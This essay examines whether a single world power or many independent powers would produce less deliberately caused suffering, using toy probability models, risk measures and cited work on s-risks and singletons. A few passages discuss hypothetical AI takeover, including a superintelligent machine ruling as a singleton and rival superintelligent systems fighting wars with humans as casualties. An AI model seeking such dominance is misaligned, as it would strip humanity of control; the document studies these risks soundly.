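# One dominant power or many: the variance argument about deliberately caused suffering

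## What does the variance argument claim?

The variance argument claims that, in the long term, a world under one supreme power could turn out much better or much worse than a world of many independent powers, because many powers with different aims tend to balance each other out. Variance is a statistical measure of how far possible outcomes lie from their average. Parts of the argument appear in debates about world government, space settlement, and artificial intelligence, where one system or its owner might someday outmatch everyone else.

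If one ruler governed the whole Earth and nobody could overthrow him, he could abolish torture everywhere if he detested it. If he enjoyed it, or thought that heretics deserved it, he could practise it everywhere, with no foreign army to stop him. If ten rulers who came to power separately each governed part of the Earth, they would rarely all be torturers, and unless torturers are rare among rulers, they would seldom all be merciful either. The amount of torture would usually fall between the two extremes. People disagree about whether someone who dreads the worst outcome should therefore prefer ten rulers.

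### One power or many

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves the agency's form open, so a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten would all qualify. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code, whose followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders until outsiders no longer benefit from refusing to adopt it.

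A world government, meaning one government over all of Earth, is only one type of singleton. It would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space lay within its reach, because it would not be supreme.

A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can overrule all the others. Writers on AI use "multipolar" a little differently. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on a discussion site that hosts much writing on AI risk, describes a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

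People easily confuse the number of supreme powers with how much the values of those in power differ. If every advanced culture came to accept the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count them together as one singleton, even without a central government. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives a similar test: humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent. On a stricter count, a thousand sovereign states with the same persecuting creed would remain a thousand powers, but their number would not help the people they persecute.

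A singleton need not be monolithic, as Bostrom points out. It could contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could set its policy. A well-meaning singleton might even maintain a range of different societies as insurance against its own mistakes. Many powers could also share one set of values. The averaging in the variance argument comes from diversity of values, so the number of powers is only a proxy for that diversity, and a decent one only where the powers arose separately.

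### Suffering that someone wants

The outcomes that worry people most in this debate are s-risks, short for suffering risks. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) defines these as events that would cause immense suffering, far beyond anything that has existed so far. S-risks differ from extinction risks because an empty planet contains no suffering. An s-risk could also occur in one part of a civilisation that flourishes in most respects.

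A year later Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted these risks by cause. Natural processes can produce suffering on a vast scale, as they do among wild animals. Suffering can also be incidental, a by-product of activities that people otherwise find desirable, as when hens suffer because people want cheap eggs. Finally, agents can cause suffering deliberately, which Baumann calls agential suffering.

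People deliberately cause suffering out of sadism or hatred, to punish, or to make the victim (or someone who cares about the victim) give in. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on movements that combine absolute certainty with a readiness for any violence, discusses punishment at length. Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this suffering is good in itself. The essay's examples include the Nazi concentration camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng. Torturers there aimed partly to deter others and extract information, but the torture often seems to have been more intense than those aims required.

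The same essay reports a survey in six countries, which kept 1,084 of 3,082 respondents after screening. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11 and 14 per cent agreed and also said elsewhere in the survey that the most evil people should suffer unbearably forever and that at least one per cent of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19 and 25 per cent did. The answers are weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power, because they came from an online sample responding to abstract hypotheticals, and many were inconsistent with each other. But they do suggest that the wish for unlimited punishment is not confined to a few tyrants.

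The variance argument applies better to deliberate suffering than to incidental suffering. Averaging across actors only helps with traits in which they differ, and people differ a good deal in whether they want anyone to be in agony but much less in their willingness to overlook suffering that comes with something they like. Intensive animal farming, for example, has spread through countries with very different governments and religions, so dividing the world among those countries has given the animals little protection.

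### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. How much deliberate suffering a world contains depends on the values of those who hold power in it.
2. In a singleton, one set of values decides the matter everywhere.
3. In a multipolar world each power decides for its own part, and where their values differ, the cruel and the humane average out.
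4. A singleton therefore has the wider spread of possible outcomes: a greater chance of a world almost free of cruelty and a greater chance of a world full of it.
5. Those who fear the worst outcomes most should therefore prefer many powers.

The first premise is a simplification, because a ruler who wants to torture also needs jailers who will obey and victims who cannot escape. The second premise is true of a dictator or a machine with fixed goals. It is doubtful for a world republic whose parliament represents everybody, because the averaging could happen before laws are made. Someone who worries about variance has much less to fear from such a republic, as long as it remains a republic.

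The third premise depends on two conditions. The powers' values must be at least partly independent of each other, as the example of the thousand like-minded states shows. The harm each power can do must also stop roughly at its own border. If one cruel power among many could make everyone suffer, adding powers would make disaster more likely, and a single ruler would start to look safer.

If the premises hold, step 4 follows from the arithmetic of averages. Step 5 is the most disputed because it does not follow from step 4. A wide spread of outcomes includes good ones as well as bad ones. If cruel people are as common among sole rulers as among the rulers of small territories, the expected amount of cruelty is the same in both worlds, and someone who picks the divided world is swapping a small chance of cruelty everywhere for a large chance of cruelty somewhere. Preferring that trade requires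 a further reason, such as the view that cruelty is worse when there is no refuge from it than when the same amount occurs and people can flee. A person whose overriding wish is that nobody, anywhere, should be tortured could accept steps 1 to 4 and still want a single ruler, since one humane decision would then be enough to prevent torture everywhere.

### Who has argued for which side

Bostrom wrote that small states can go bad too, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." That point is about the spread of outcomes. He also argued that when a single state goes wrong in a divided world, rivals may overtake or invade it, part of its population may emigrate, and the example of better-run neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton faces none of this. Bostrom's own illustrations are stagnation and ruinous economic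 policy, but if these mechanisms also work against cruelty, then division lowers the average amount of suffering as well as narrowing the spread, and step 5 no longer has to rest on a special aversion to the worst case.

The averaging step appears most explicitly in *The value of moral diversity*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. The article is about how many people should share power for the future to be nearly as good as possible. In its simplest model, a few powerholders ("bodhisattvas") want to fill the universe with flourishing lives, a few rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, and everyone else is content with a small share nearby. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' portion of the contested resources. While there are so few powerholders that none of them may be a bodhisattva, each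 additional powerholder raises the expected value. Once there are enough, adding more reduces the variance but leaves the expected value unchanged. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value levels off at one half.

Forethought then adds a fourth type, the destroyer, whose presence reduces the value of everything to zero, including what others control. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million is a destroyer, in which case adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and hurts beyond that. It considers it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone, and concedes that real powerholders would resemble each other more than randomly chosen people do, especially after a coup by a close-knit group. The model has a larger gap for the question of cruelty, because its lowest possible score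 is zero. A universe full of torture would rate no worse than an empty one, so the model leaves out the outcomes that matter most to people who worry about s-risks.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument for many powers in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligent AI or several would be safer for humanity. If each new system has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of a friendly master. In a large population of systems, by the law of large numbers, about a tenth will be friendly, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think these could act as humanity's advocates and coalition partners. They tentatively prefer many systems, but they warn that long wars among them could make humans civilian casualties.

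The reasoning depends on a friendly minority being enough for survival, so it does not carry over to cruelty unchanged. If one system in ten is cruel, a single winner has a nine-in-ten chance of not being cruel, while a large population will almost certainly include some cruel systems. Whether the large population is better depends on how well the humane nine-tenths can restrain the rest, which the thought experiment does not settle.

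Bostrom also makes much of the opposing case, and he thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A world of many independent agencies may be unable to avoid arms races, a scramble for space that burns up the resources everyone wanted, or evolutionary pressures with dreadful results. He also raises a risk that bears directly on step 5. In a divided world, a single state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological lead, use it to harm everyone else, and become a singleton that way, so resisting a world order formed by agreement could lead to one imposed by conquest. *Singleton*, a post on the risks and benefits of one world government, similarly argues that a single government would ease most of the large threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but not the threat of a stable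 tyranny kept in place by mass surveillance.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises the objection most closely related to cruelty. In a future that spans galaxies, fanatics who permanently held one per cent of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and a divided world might be unable to remove them. Their small share would be less of a comfort than it is today, when fanatical regimes rule only a small part of the world's population. The essay does not recommend crushing them at all costs, because such absolutism would itself risk war. The philosopher Émile Torres also worries about war, and expects scattered civilisations in space to fight each other with no common authority able to stop them. On either view, even the middling outcomes expected of a divided world may involve more suffering than anyone has ever seen.

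## Does dividing power lower the expected amount of deliberate suffering?

Averaging alone narrows the spread of outcomes without changing the expected amount of suffering. Any change in the expectation must come from how much more suffering a cruel ruler causes as his power grows, from who tends to win sole power, or from what rival powers do to one another. A small model helps separate these effects.

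*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* defines expected suffering as the sum, over all possible futures, of the suffering in each one multiplied by that future's probability. The model below uses round placeholder numbers, only to illustrate whether each assumption raises or lowers expected suffering.

### Averaging alone

Suppose anyone who might hold power is cruel with probability p, meaning that he would cause deliberate suffering if he had the means, whatever his motive. Everyone else causes none. Let g(x) be the suffering a cruel actor causes when he controls a share x of the world's resources, scaled so that g(1) = 1 is the suffering a cruel ruler of the whole world would cause over his entire reign.

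In the simplest version g(x) = x, so a cruel ruler of half the world causes half as much suffering as a cruel ruler of all of it. With one ruler, suffering is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its expectation is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that expectation, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the world is divided equally among n rulers whose characters are independent, each ruler adds p/n to the expected suffering, for a total of p. Each also adds p(1 − p)/n² to the variance, for a total of p(1 − p)/n. Ten rulers therefore produce the same expected suffering as one ruler, with a tenth of the variance.

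If p = 1% and n = 10, the expected deliberate suffering is 1% of the maximum under either one ruler or ten. With one ruler, there is a 99% chance of no deliberate suffering and a 1% chance of the maximum. With ten, the chance that all of them are humane is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance of some deliberate suffering rises from 1% to 9.6%. In most of those cases, exactly one ruler is cruel and the suffering is a tenth of the maximum. The overall chance that two or more are cruel is about 0.4%, and the chance that five or more are cruel is roughly one in 41 million.

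Dividing power makes the worst case very unlikely, but it also makes a world free of cruelty less likely. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* suggests measuring the dominance of extreme cases by the share of expected suffering that falls in, for example, the worst 1% of futures. That share is 100% in the sole-ruler world and about 14% in the ten-ruler world.

Dividing power among ten rulers does not change the risk for a person who does not know where on Earth she will be born. With a sole ruler, her chance of living under a cruel one is 1%. With ten rulers, it is more likely that at least one is cruel, but she has only a one-in-ten chance of being any given ruler's subject, so her risk is still 1%.

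The expectation also doesn't depend on whether the rulers' values are independent or whether they hold equal power, though both matter a good deal for the variance. If ten rulers were perfect copies of each other, the variance would be the same as under a sole ruler. If one power held 91% of the world and nine others held 1% each, the expectation would remain 1%, but the variance would be about 83% of what it is under a sole ruler, because the nine small powers would average out little of the variation from the large one.

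### The same result for fallible managers

In economics, Sah and Stiglitz (1991) reached this result differently. In *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, they asked how the quality of managers changes when fewer people control appointments. Their model economy consists of separate hierarchies, each with one boss. Managers are either good or bad at choosing other managers. A good boss picks a good manager with probability q₁ and a bad boss does so with a lower probability q₂, where both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. Each boss chooses his own successor and the successors of all his subordinates, but has no say over other hierarchies. An economy is more centralised if a larger proportion of its managers work in large hierarchies.

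In the long run, the chance that a boss is good settles at q₂/(1 − q₁ + q₂). This chance does not depend on the size of his hierarchy, so the expected number of good managers is the same however centralised the economy is. The variance is higher in a more centralised economy because each person who appoints managers, whether a good or bad judge, fills many posts at once.

Suppose that a good boss picks a good manager 90% of the time and a bad boss does so 30% of the time. In the long run, three-quarters of managers are then good. In an economy of two one-person firms, the chance that both managers are bad is 6.25% and the chance that both are good is 56.25%. If one boss fills both posts, these chances rise to 13% and 63%. The average number of good managers is 1.5 in both cases.

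Sah and Stiglitz prove that, with two managers, centralisation makes extreme outcomes more likely without changing the average, which statisticians call a mean-preserving spread. For larger economies, they prove that the variance rises and report that the all-good and all-bad cases both become more likely, but they only conjecture that the whole distribution is a mean-preserving spread.

The model of cruel rulers is close to a limiting case of the model of managers. If good bosses chose almost only good managers and bad bosses almost only bad ones, each hierarchy would take on the character of its boss, as each territory here takes on the character of its ruler, and the two models would have the same variance formula. The main difference is motive, since a bad manager does not want to choose badly and might welcome advice, whereas a torturer will resist correction. This does not change the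 variance, but it makes a bad outcome harder to repair under a cruel ruler.

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, applied the idea to government. He compares a society's "preceptors", his word for leaders, planners and senior officials, to investment managers who each look after an equal share of a fortune. If the managers are drawn at random from the same pool, the fortune's expected value doesn't depend on how many there are, but it is more volatile when there are fewer. A dictatorship can get a Lee Kuan Yew, whom many credit with Singapore's success, or an Idi Amin, whose rule was disastrous for Uganda.

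For the averages to match, Sah has to assume that replacing one manager with two of the same ability, each with half the money, leaves the odds of every total return unchanged. This assumption corresponds to g(x) = x. He does not claim that centralised and decentralised societies perform equally well on average in reality, and there is no better reason to think that cruelty is exactly proportional to power.

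Sah and Stiglitz also consider joint decisions, which can give a single organisation an advantage unrelated to averaging. In their example, the centralised economy adopts a project only if both of its managers accept it, while the decentralised economy adopts it if either one does. Similarly, if two independently chosen officials must both approve before a world government can persecute anyone, and each is cruel with probability 1%, the chance of persecution is one in 10,000. If the two instead rule separate halves of the world, the chance that at least one persecutes is almost 2%.

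Requiring consent is a strong protection, but only if the officials are independent. In the centralised economy, one boss picks both managers, so they tend to resemble each other. A cruel leader removes the protection if he appoints the people who are meant to veto him.

### When suffering does not keep pace with power

If g is curved, dividing power changes the expected amount of suffering as well as the spread. The logic is similar to Sah and Stiglitz's finding that centralisation lowers expected output if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and raises it if each adds more. However, their curve applies to the total number of good managers, while g applies to each cruel actor separately.

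With n equal rulers, the expected number of cruel ones is n × p. Each causes g(1/n) suffering, so the expected total is n × p × g(1/n).

Suppose first that suffering grows less than proportionally with a cruel ruler's share of the world, so that g(x) = √x. A cruel ruler with a tenth of the world then causes 31.6% as much suffering as one who rules all of it. Ten rulers include 0.1 cruel ones on average, so the expected suffering is 3.16% of what a cruel sole ruler would cause, compared with 1% when there is one ruler who may or may not be cruel. Now suppose that suffering grows more than proportionally, so that g(x) = x². A cruel ruler with a tenth of the world then causes 1% as much suffering as one who rules all of it, and the expected suffering with ten rulers falls to 0.1%.

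| How suffering grows with a cruel ruler's share x | Caused by a cruel ruler of a tenth of the world | Expected, one ruler | Expected, ten rulers | Expected, a hundred rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any share is enough for the full amount | 100% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| √x | 31.6% | 1% | 3.16% | 10% |
| x | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| x² | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The percentages are relative to the suffering that one cruel ruler of the whole world would cause. In the top two rows the total can exceed 100%, because several cruel rulers who each cause as much suffering as they want can together cause more than one such ruler would alone.

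The chance that at least one of ten rulers is cruel is 9.6% in every row. The expected amount of deliberate suffering differs between rows only because of how much a cruel ruler causes with a small share of power. A person could therefore accept everything the variance argument assumes about people's values and still conclude either that dividing power lowers the expected amount or that it doesn't.

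The curve relating power to suffering need not bend the same way throughout. A torturer may need a minimum of territory to staff his prisons and keep outsiders away from them. Suppose he needs 1% of the world, and having more makes no difference to the suffering he causes. Then dividing the world among ten equal powers multiplies the expected suffering by ten, and dividing it among a hundred multiplies it by a hundred. With more than a hundred equal powers, none is big enough and the suffering drops to zero. Real thresholds would be less abrupt, but adding powers could still increase expected suffering up to a point and reduce it beyond that.

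Sah describes a threshold that favours dispersed authority. A country whose wealth falls below some critical level may lose its credit, shelve its projects and perform badly for many years. One bad dictator can push a country below that level, so centralised societies fall behind decentralised ones over time even if both start with equal averages. Cruelty could have a similar threshold. If a cruel ruler of the whole world could make himself impossible to remove, and a cruel ruler of a tenth of it could not, the sole ruler would cause far more than ten times as much suffering because he would last longer. Since g counts the whole reign, it would then curve steeply upwards near x = 1.

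### Sadists, punishers and maximisers

A sadist in the narrow sense enjoys making people suffer, and even a small country can supply more victims than he has time for. For him g probably rises fast and then flattens, so dividing the world among ten such people would cause roughly ten times as much suffering as giving it all to one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives some support to this. It describes most malevolent people as fairly self-centred and opportunistic, and as easier to buy off through trade. It also suggests that most people with only selfish wants would be happy with a galaxy or two.

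The curve may not be this flat for a sadist who governs. He may want everyone in the world to fear him, so the more people there are, the more he wants to frighten. He also lets cruel subordinates act on their cruelty, and a larger state has more of them. An absolute ruler who merely tolerates torture in his police stations will cause suffering roughly in proportion to their number.

When a ruler wants to punish a fixed set of enemies, the curve depends mostly on where those enemies live. If they live throughout the world and each ruler can reach only those in his own territory, each enemy is at risk from only one ruler. If that ruler is as likely to hate them as a sole ruler would be, the expected suffering is p, however many rulers there are.

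Often, though, the hated group lives outside the ruler's territory. A zealot who governs only his fellow believers has few infidels within reach, but he would have all of them if he conquered the world. Most of the Jews whom Nazi Germany murdered had lived outside its pre-war borders. For this kind of hatred, g curves upwards, and confining each ruler to his own territory protects people. Hatred between neighbours can have the opposite effect. A minority living under a local majority with an old grudge might be safer under a distant world ruler who knows nothing of that grudge.

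The curve is flattest when borders don't limit whom a ruler can punish, perhaps because he can abduct people abroad. If any of ten rulers could seize the same people, those people would suffer whenever at least one ruler hated them. The expected suffering would then be 9.6%, nearly ten times the figure for a sole ruler.

A set of enemies can also be large. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that ordinary people usually want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and not with extreme or permanent suffering. Yet in the survey it reports, more than half of respondents said that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%.

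A movement that wants as much punishment as possible is the hardest to satisfy. According to the essay, most people are satisficers, who stop once they have enough, but fanatics tend to maximise. The essay also describes "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to show their commitment by demanding ever harsher measures. These spirals can keep widening the definition of an enemy, so that there is always someone left to punish. Doubling such a movement's resources should about double the suffering it causes, which makes g roughly a straight line.

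The curve may bend slightly upwards, because a power with rivals must spend some of its resources on defence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts North Korea's spending on its military and nuclear programme at around a quarter of its economy. If each of ten fanatical powers spent a quarter of its resources on defence and a sole ruler spent nothing, the expected suffering would be 0.75% with ten powers and 1% with one. This effect is much weaker than the one in the x² row of the table. It is hard to see what would produce a curve that steep unless greater size also made a power permanent or gave it access to victims abroad.

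The maximisers probably matter most, because they would use much more of the world than other cruel actors, a difference hidden by setting g(1) = 1 for everyone. Suppose that nine in ten cruel actors are sadists who, given the whole world, would torture a thousand people, and one in ten is a zealot who would torture a million. With p = 1%, a sole ruler tortures 1,009 people on average, and the zealots account for a thousand of them. If ten rulers divide the world, with the sadists following √x and the zealots following x, the sadists' contribution rises from 9 to about 28 and the zealots' stays at a thousand. The total rises by only about 2%, even though sadists outnumber zealots nine to one.

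This is only a thought experiment, and the essay's claim that fanatics are more ambitious in their cruelty is a judgment based on the careers of people like Hitler and Mao. The types also overlap. In the survey, respondents who wanted someone to create hell scored somewhat higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on measures of fanaticism (correlations between 0.26 and 0.37). Still, if anyone's appetite for suffering grows in proportion to their power, that appetite is likely to determine the expected amount of suffering, and dividing power changes little by itself in that person's case.

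### The fuller comparison

Several things that the simple model leaves out could change the expected amount even with a straight-line g. Putting them in gives the comparison

**p₁ · g(1)** against **n · p · g(1/n) · (1 − a) + T**

The left side is the expected deliberate suffering under a sole ruler, and the right side is the same quantity in a world of n equal powers. The symbol p₁ is the chance that a sole ruler is cruel, which may differ from p because the struggle for supreme power may favour some kinds of people over others. The symbol a is the share of suffering that other powers prevent by intervening or that victims avoid by escaping. T is the suffering that results when powers carry out threats against each other. It is a separate term because a power that isn't cruel may still make threats to get something from a rival who cares about the victims.

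When g is a straight line, the comparison is between p₁ and p(1 − a) + T. If a sole ruler is exactly as likely to be cruel as anyone else (p₁ = p), any suffering that neighbours prevent favours dividing power. With p = 1% and a = 30%, the expected amount is 0.7% under ten powers and 1% under one, provided that nobody carries out any threats. Threats that added 0.3 percentage points would cancel the gain.

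If the suffering a cruel actor causes grows more slowly than its share of power, division starts at a large disadvantage. With ten powers and g(x) = √x, and assuming again that p₁ = p and T = 0, intervention and escape would have to prevent 68% of the suffering to break even with a sole ruler. Without intervention or escape, ten powers would break even only if the sole ruler were a little over three times as likely to be cruel as the average actor. If suffering grows faster than the share of power, with g(x) = x², ten powers cause less expected suffering unless the sole ruler is at most a tenth as likely to be cruel as the average actor, or threats add a great deal.

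The comparison crudely treats people as either cruel or harmless and assumes every power is the same size. It also counts only deliberate suffering, so it leaves out the ordinary misery of a war between powers and any good a humane world government might do besides refraining from torture.

It also treats a and T as separate numbers, although they probably move together. A power that can enter its neighbour's territory to free prisoners can also enter it to take hostages. If borders are nearly impossible to cross by force, powers will find it harder both to rescue each other's victims and to hurt each other's people. So anyone who argues for a divided world because neighbours will step in against a torturer is relying on the same capabilities that let neighbours coerce each other.

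## If the average is the same, does the spread matter?

Someone who counts only expected suffering is indifferent between two options that carry the same amount of it. To her, a 1% chance of a million victims is as bad as ten thousand victims for certain. If suffering grows in proportion to power, she is therefore also indifferent between one ruler and ten. To prefer either, she needs a reason to give a victim more weight in some futures than in others.

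### Reasons to care about the spread

The obvious reason the spread might matter is aversion to risk. The philosopher Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 new species. Another will show her 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the odds are even. The second reserve offers more expected pleasure, equivalent to 50 species rather than 49, yet choosing the first seems quite reasonable. Pettigrew argues that a theory of what is good settles what to aim for, but not how to choose under uncertainty.

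Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's method for valuing a gamble. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that, and adds the gain from each successively better outcome. In ordinary expected utility, she multiplies each gain by the probability of doing at least that well. In Buchak's version, she multiplies it by a function R of that probability. With R(x) = x^1.5, which Pettigrew regards as moderate risk aversion, a 50% chance counts as about 35%, and the birdwatcher would swap the gamble for a guaranteed 36 species.

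Under this function, the sole ruler is as bad as a guaranteed 1.50% of the maximum and the ten rulers are as bad as a guaranteed 1.47%. The variance argument predicts this order, but the gap is tiny because the curve x^1.5 is almost straight near certainty. It therefore multiplies every small chance of disaster, total or partial, by about one and a half. Only a much sharper aversion, concentrated on the rarest disasters, would produce a large gap between the two worlds.

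Risk aversion has a far larger effect where there are rare good outcomes to discount. Pettigrew imagines a long happy future with a probability of one in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one with a probability of one in ten million. Without risk aversion, the miserable future counts a hundredth as much as the happy one. Under the same R, it counts nearly five times as much. He calculates that a moderately risk-averse donor should then fund a peaceful end to humanity rather than extinction prevention. Pettigrew doesn't say whether to accept this conclusion or reject the premises. Anyone who wants many powers because of risk aversion, but rejects this conclusion, has to explain why risk aversion is sound in one case and unsound in the other.

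We also have to decide whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak holds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, but he agrees that cautious people deserve extra weight when a choice could seriously harm them. His example is a climber leading seven others on a rope. Five of the eight would risk the summit and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because if she falls they all fall. The comparison with world orders is imperfect, since most of the people affected by a choice between them don't exist yet, and the choice will help determine who they are.

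The spread would also matter if suffering got worse more than proportionally as it grew. If badness rose with the square of the amount, ten rulers would be about a ninth as bad as one. But this view is hard to defend, because it means the millionth victim's agony adds more badness than the first victim's. Derek Parfit wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines", as quoted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. If each additional unit of suffering is equally bad, a person would be indifferent between one ruler and ten.

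Some people hold that extreme suffering outweighs any amount of milder suffering. On its own, this view doesn't favour many powers over one. If a cruel ruler of a tenth of the world tortures a tenth as many people as a cruel ruler of the whole world would, just as severely, the expected number of torture victims is the same whether the world has one ruler or ten. The view favours division only if total power brings a worse kind of suffering, for example because a sole ruler can keep his victims alive and out of reach for longer. Absolute priorities are also often criticised as too extreme. Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, discuss the rule that the worst-off person always comes first. It would require giving her a trivial benefit rather than giving an enormous one to each of any number of other people who are also quite badly off. They report that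 most theorists find this implausibly extreme. Similarly, someone who gives torture absolute priority would have to accept any amount of ordinary misery to cut the risk of torture by one in a billion.

The least philosophical reason to care about the spread is that outsiders may be able to repair a partial disaster, while a total one leaves no outsiders. If they can, suffering grows faster than power, so the two averages were not equal to begin with.

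### Measuring the worst tail

Variance is a poor measure for someone who fears the worst futures, because outcomes better than average raise it just as much as equally large departures in the other direction. If a sole ruler will be either cruel or not, the variance in suffering is the same whether the chance of cruelty is 99% or 1%.

Two worlds can have the same average suffering and the same variance but different risks of catastrophe. Suppose a competent world government has a 99% chance of leaving 99 units of suffering in the world and a 1% chance of falling to a tyrant, which would leave 199. A quarrelsome, divided world has a 99% chance of 101 units and a 1% chance of a lasting peace that leaves only 1. Both have an average of 100 units and a variance of 99, but only the world government could lead to 199 units.

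Economists noticed long ago that variance is an incomplete measure of risk. Samuelson (1967), in *General Proof That Diversification Pays*, granted that variance gives exact content to the advice about eggs and baskets, but he was dissatisfied with any analysis that used only the average and the variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1969), in *Increasing Risk*, proposed a stricter test, under which one prospect is riskier than another with the same average if it amounts to the other plus added noise. Rasmusen, an economist who has taught the paper, explains that this test, unlike a comparison of variances, is equivalent to asking whether every risk-averse person would prefer the other prospect. One ruler is also riskier than ten by the stricter test, so variance gives the right ranking in that case, but it may not when world orders differ in more than the number of rulers.

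Finance has moved from variance to other measures of risk. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), the most popular became value-at-risk, the loss exceeded in only, say, 1% of cases. Value-at-risk ignores how far losses go beyond that threshold. Expected shortfall fixes this by averaging the losses in those worst cases. The equivalent here is the average amount of deliberate suffering in the worst 1% of futures, or whatever share one chooses.

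| Share of futures, counting from the worst | Average suffering, one ruler | Average suffering, ten rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 100% | 14% |
| Worst 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Worst 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All futures | 1% | 1% |

The percentages are on the same scale as before, with p = 1% and suffering proportional to power. Dividing power among ten rulers makes the worst 1% of futures about a seventh as bad. Over the worst 10%, the advantage disappears, because that slice includes every future with any deliberate suffering, whether there are ten rulers or one. The result therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. Someone who picks 1% has already decided that rare catastrophes matter more than cruelties that are ten times as likely and a tenth as large.

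### Do the worst futures contain most of the suffering?

A person who counts only the sum might still concentrate on the worst futures, if they contain most of it. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann tests whether they do with the Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality. He treats each possible future like a household and its suffering like income. The coefficient ranges from 0, when every future contains the same amount of suffering, to nearly 1, when a few futures contain almost all of it. Baumann suggests 0.75 as the point where extreme outcomes dominate, and he puts the coefficient for global income between 0.61 and 0.68.

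The answer depends on the shape of the distribution. When many independent factors add up, the total follows a normal distribution, which extreme cases don't dominate. An exponential distribution has a coefficient of 0.5. When independent factors multiply, the total follows a log-normal distribution, and the coefficient depends on a parameter σ, which measures how widely the total varies. At σ = 1, a future one standard deviation worse than the median contains 2.7 times as much suffering as the median, and the coefficient is 0.52. At σ = 2, it contains 7.4 times as much, and the coefficient is 0.84. The coefficient of a Pareto distribution, which researchers often fit to war casualties, can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the tail is heavy enough.

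Baumann thinks a log-normal distribution is plausible for future suffering, because factors such as the distribution of values and the degree of conflict would multiply each other. He doesn't claim to know σ, the parameter that sets the spread. Even at σ = 2, the worst 1% of futures would hold about 37% of expected suffering, and the worst 10% about 76%.

 Heavy tails of this kind spread the total over a good many bad futures.

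Baumann also considers more familiar harms. The deadliest wars and natural disasters account for a large share of all casualties, so it makes sense to focus on them, but the case for focusing on the worst crimes is less clear. Future suffering might be more concentrated in the worst cases than any of these harms, since most futures probably contain almost none compared with what is physically possible. But he doubts that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between states of the world, and war casualties also vary enormously. He also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. He cautiously concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

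The Gini coefficient distinguishes poorly between world orders. It is 0.99 for one ruler and 0.91 for ten, both far above Baumann's threshold, although the worst futures under ten rulers are much milder. This is because the coefficient measures how unevenly suffering is spread across futures, and most futures contain none under either arrangement. A high coefficient also gives no reason to split one large disaster into several smaller ones, because someone who counts only total suffering sees no benefit in moving victims from the worst futures to milder ones.

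Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethical views that give priority to suffering, replied to Baumann in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. He accepts that a heavy tail justifies paying less attention to the mildest scenarios, but not that it justifies concentrating on a few. For example, the richest 1% of people in the United States owned 35% of the wealth in 2007, so a much larger group is needed to account for half. Word frequencies are even more lopsided, yet it takes 135 words to make up half of a standard collection of American English. The richest 1% also number more than three million people, who made their money in many different ways, and the worst 1% of futures could be just as varied.

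The variance argument is limited if the worst futures include wars among many powers as well as tyranny under one, because avoiding a singleton would then rule out only some of them. Vinding adds that the worst sources of suffering may be ones nobody has thought of, and that a measure that helps a little across many scenarios can prevent more suffering than one aimed at the very worst ones.

### What a narrow spread gives up

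For people who also value flourishing, narrowing the spread has a drawback, because it makes the best futures less likely too. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define a mostly-great future as one that achieves more than half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, with extinction set at zero. They argue that very few futures qualify. A rich, free and content society could still lose most of the available value through a single mistake, perhaps in how it treats digital minds or uses resources in space.

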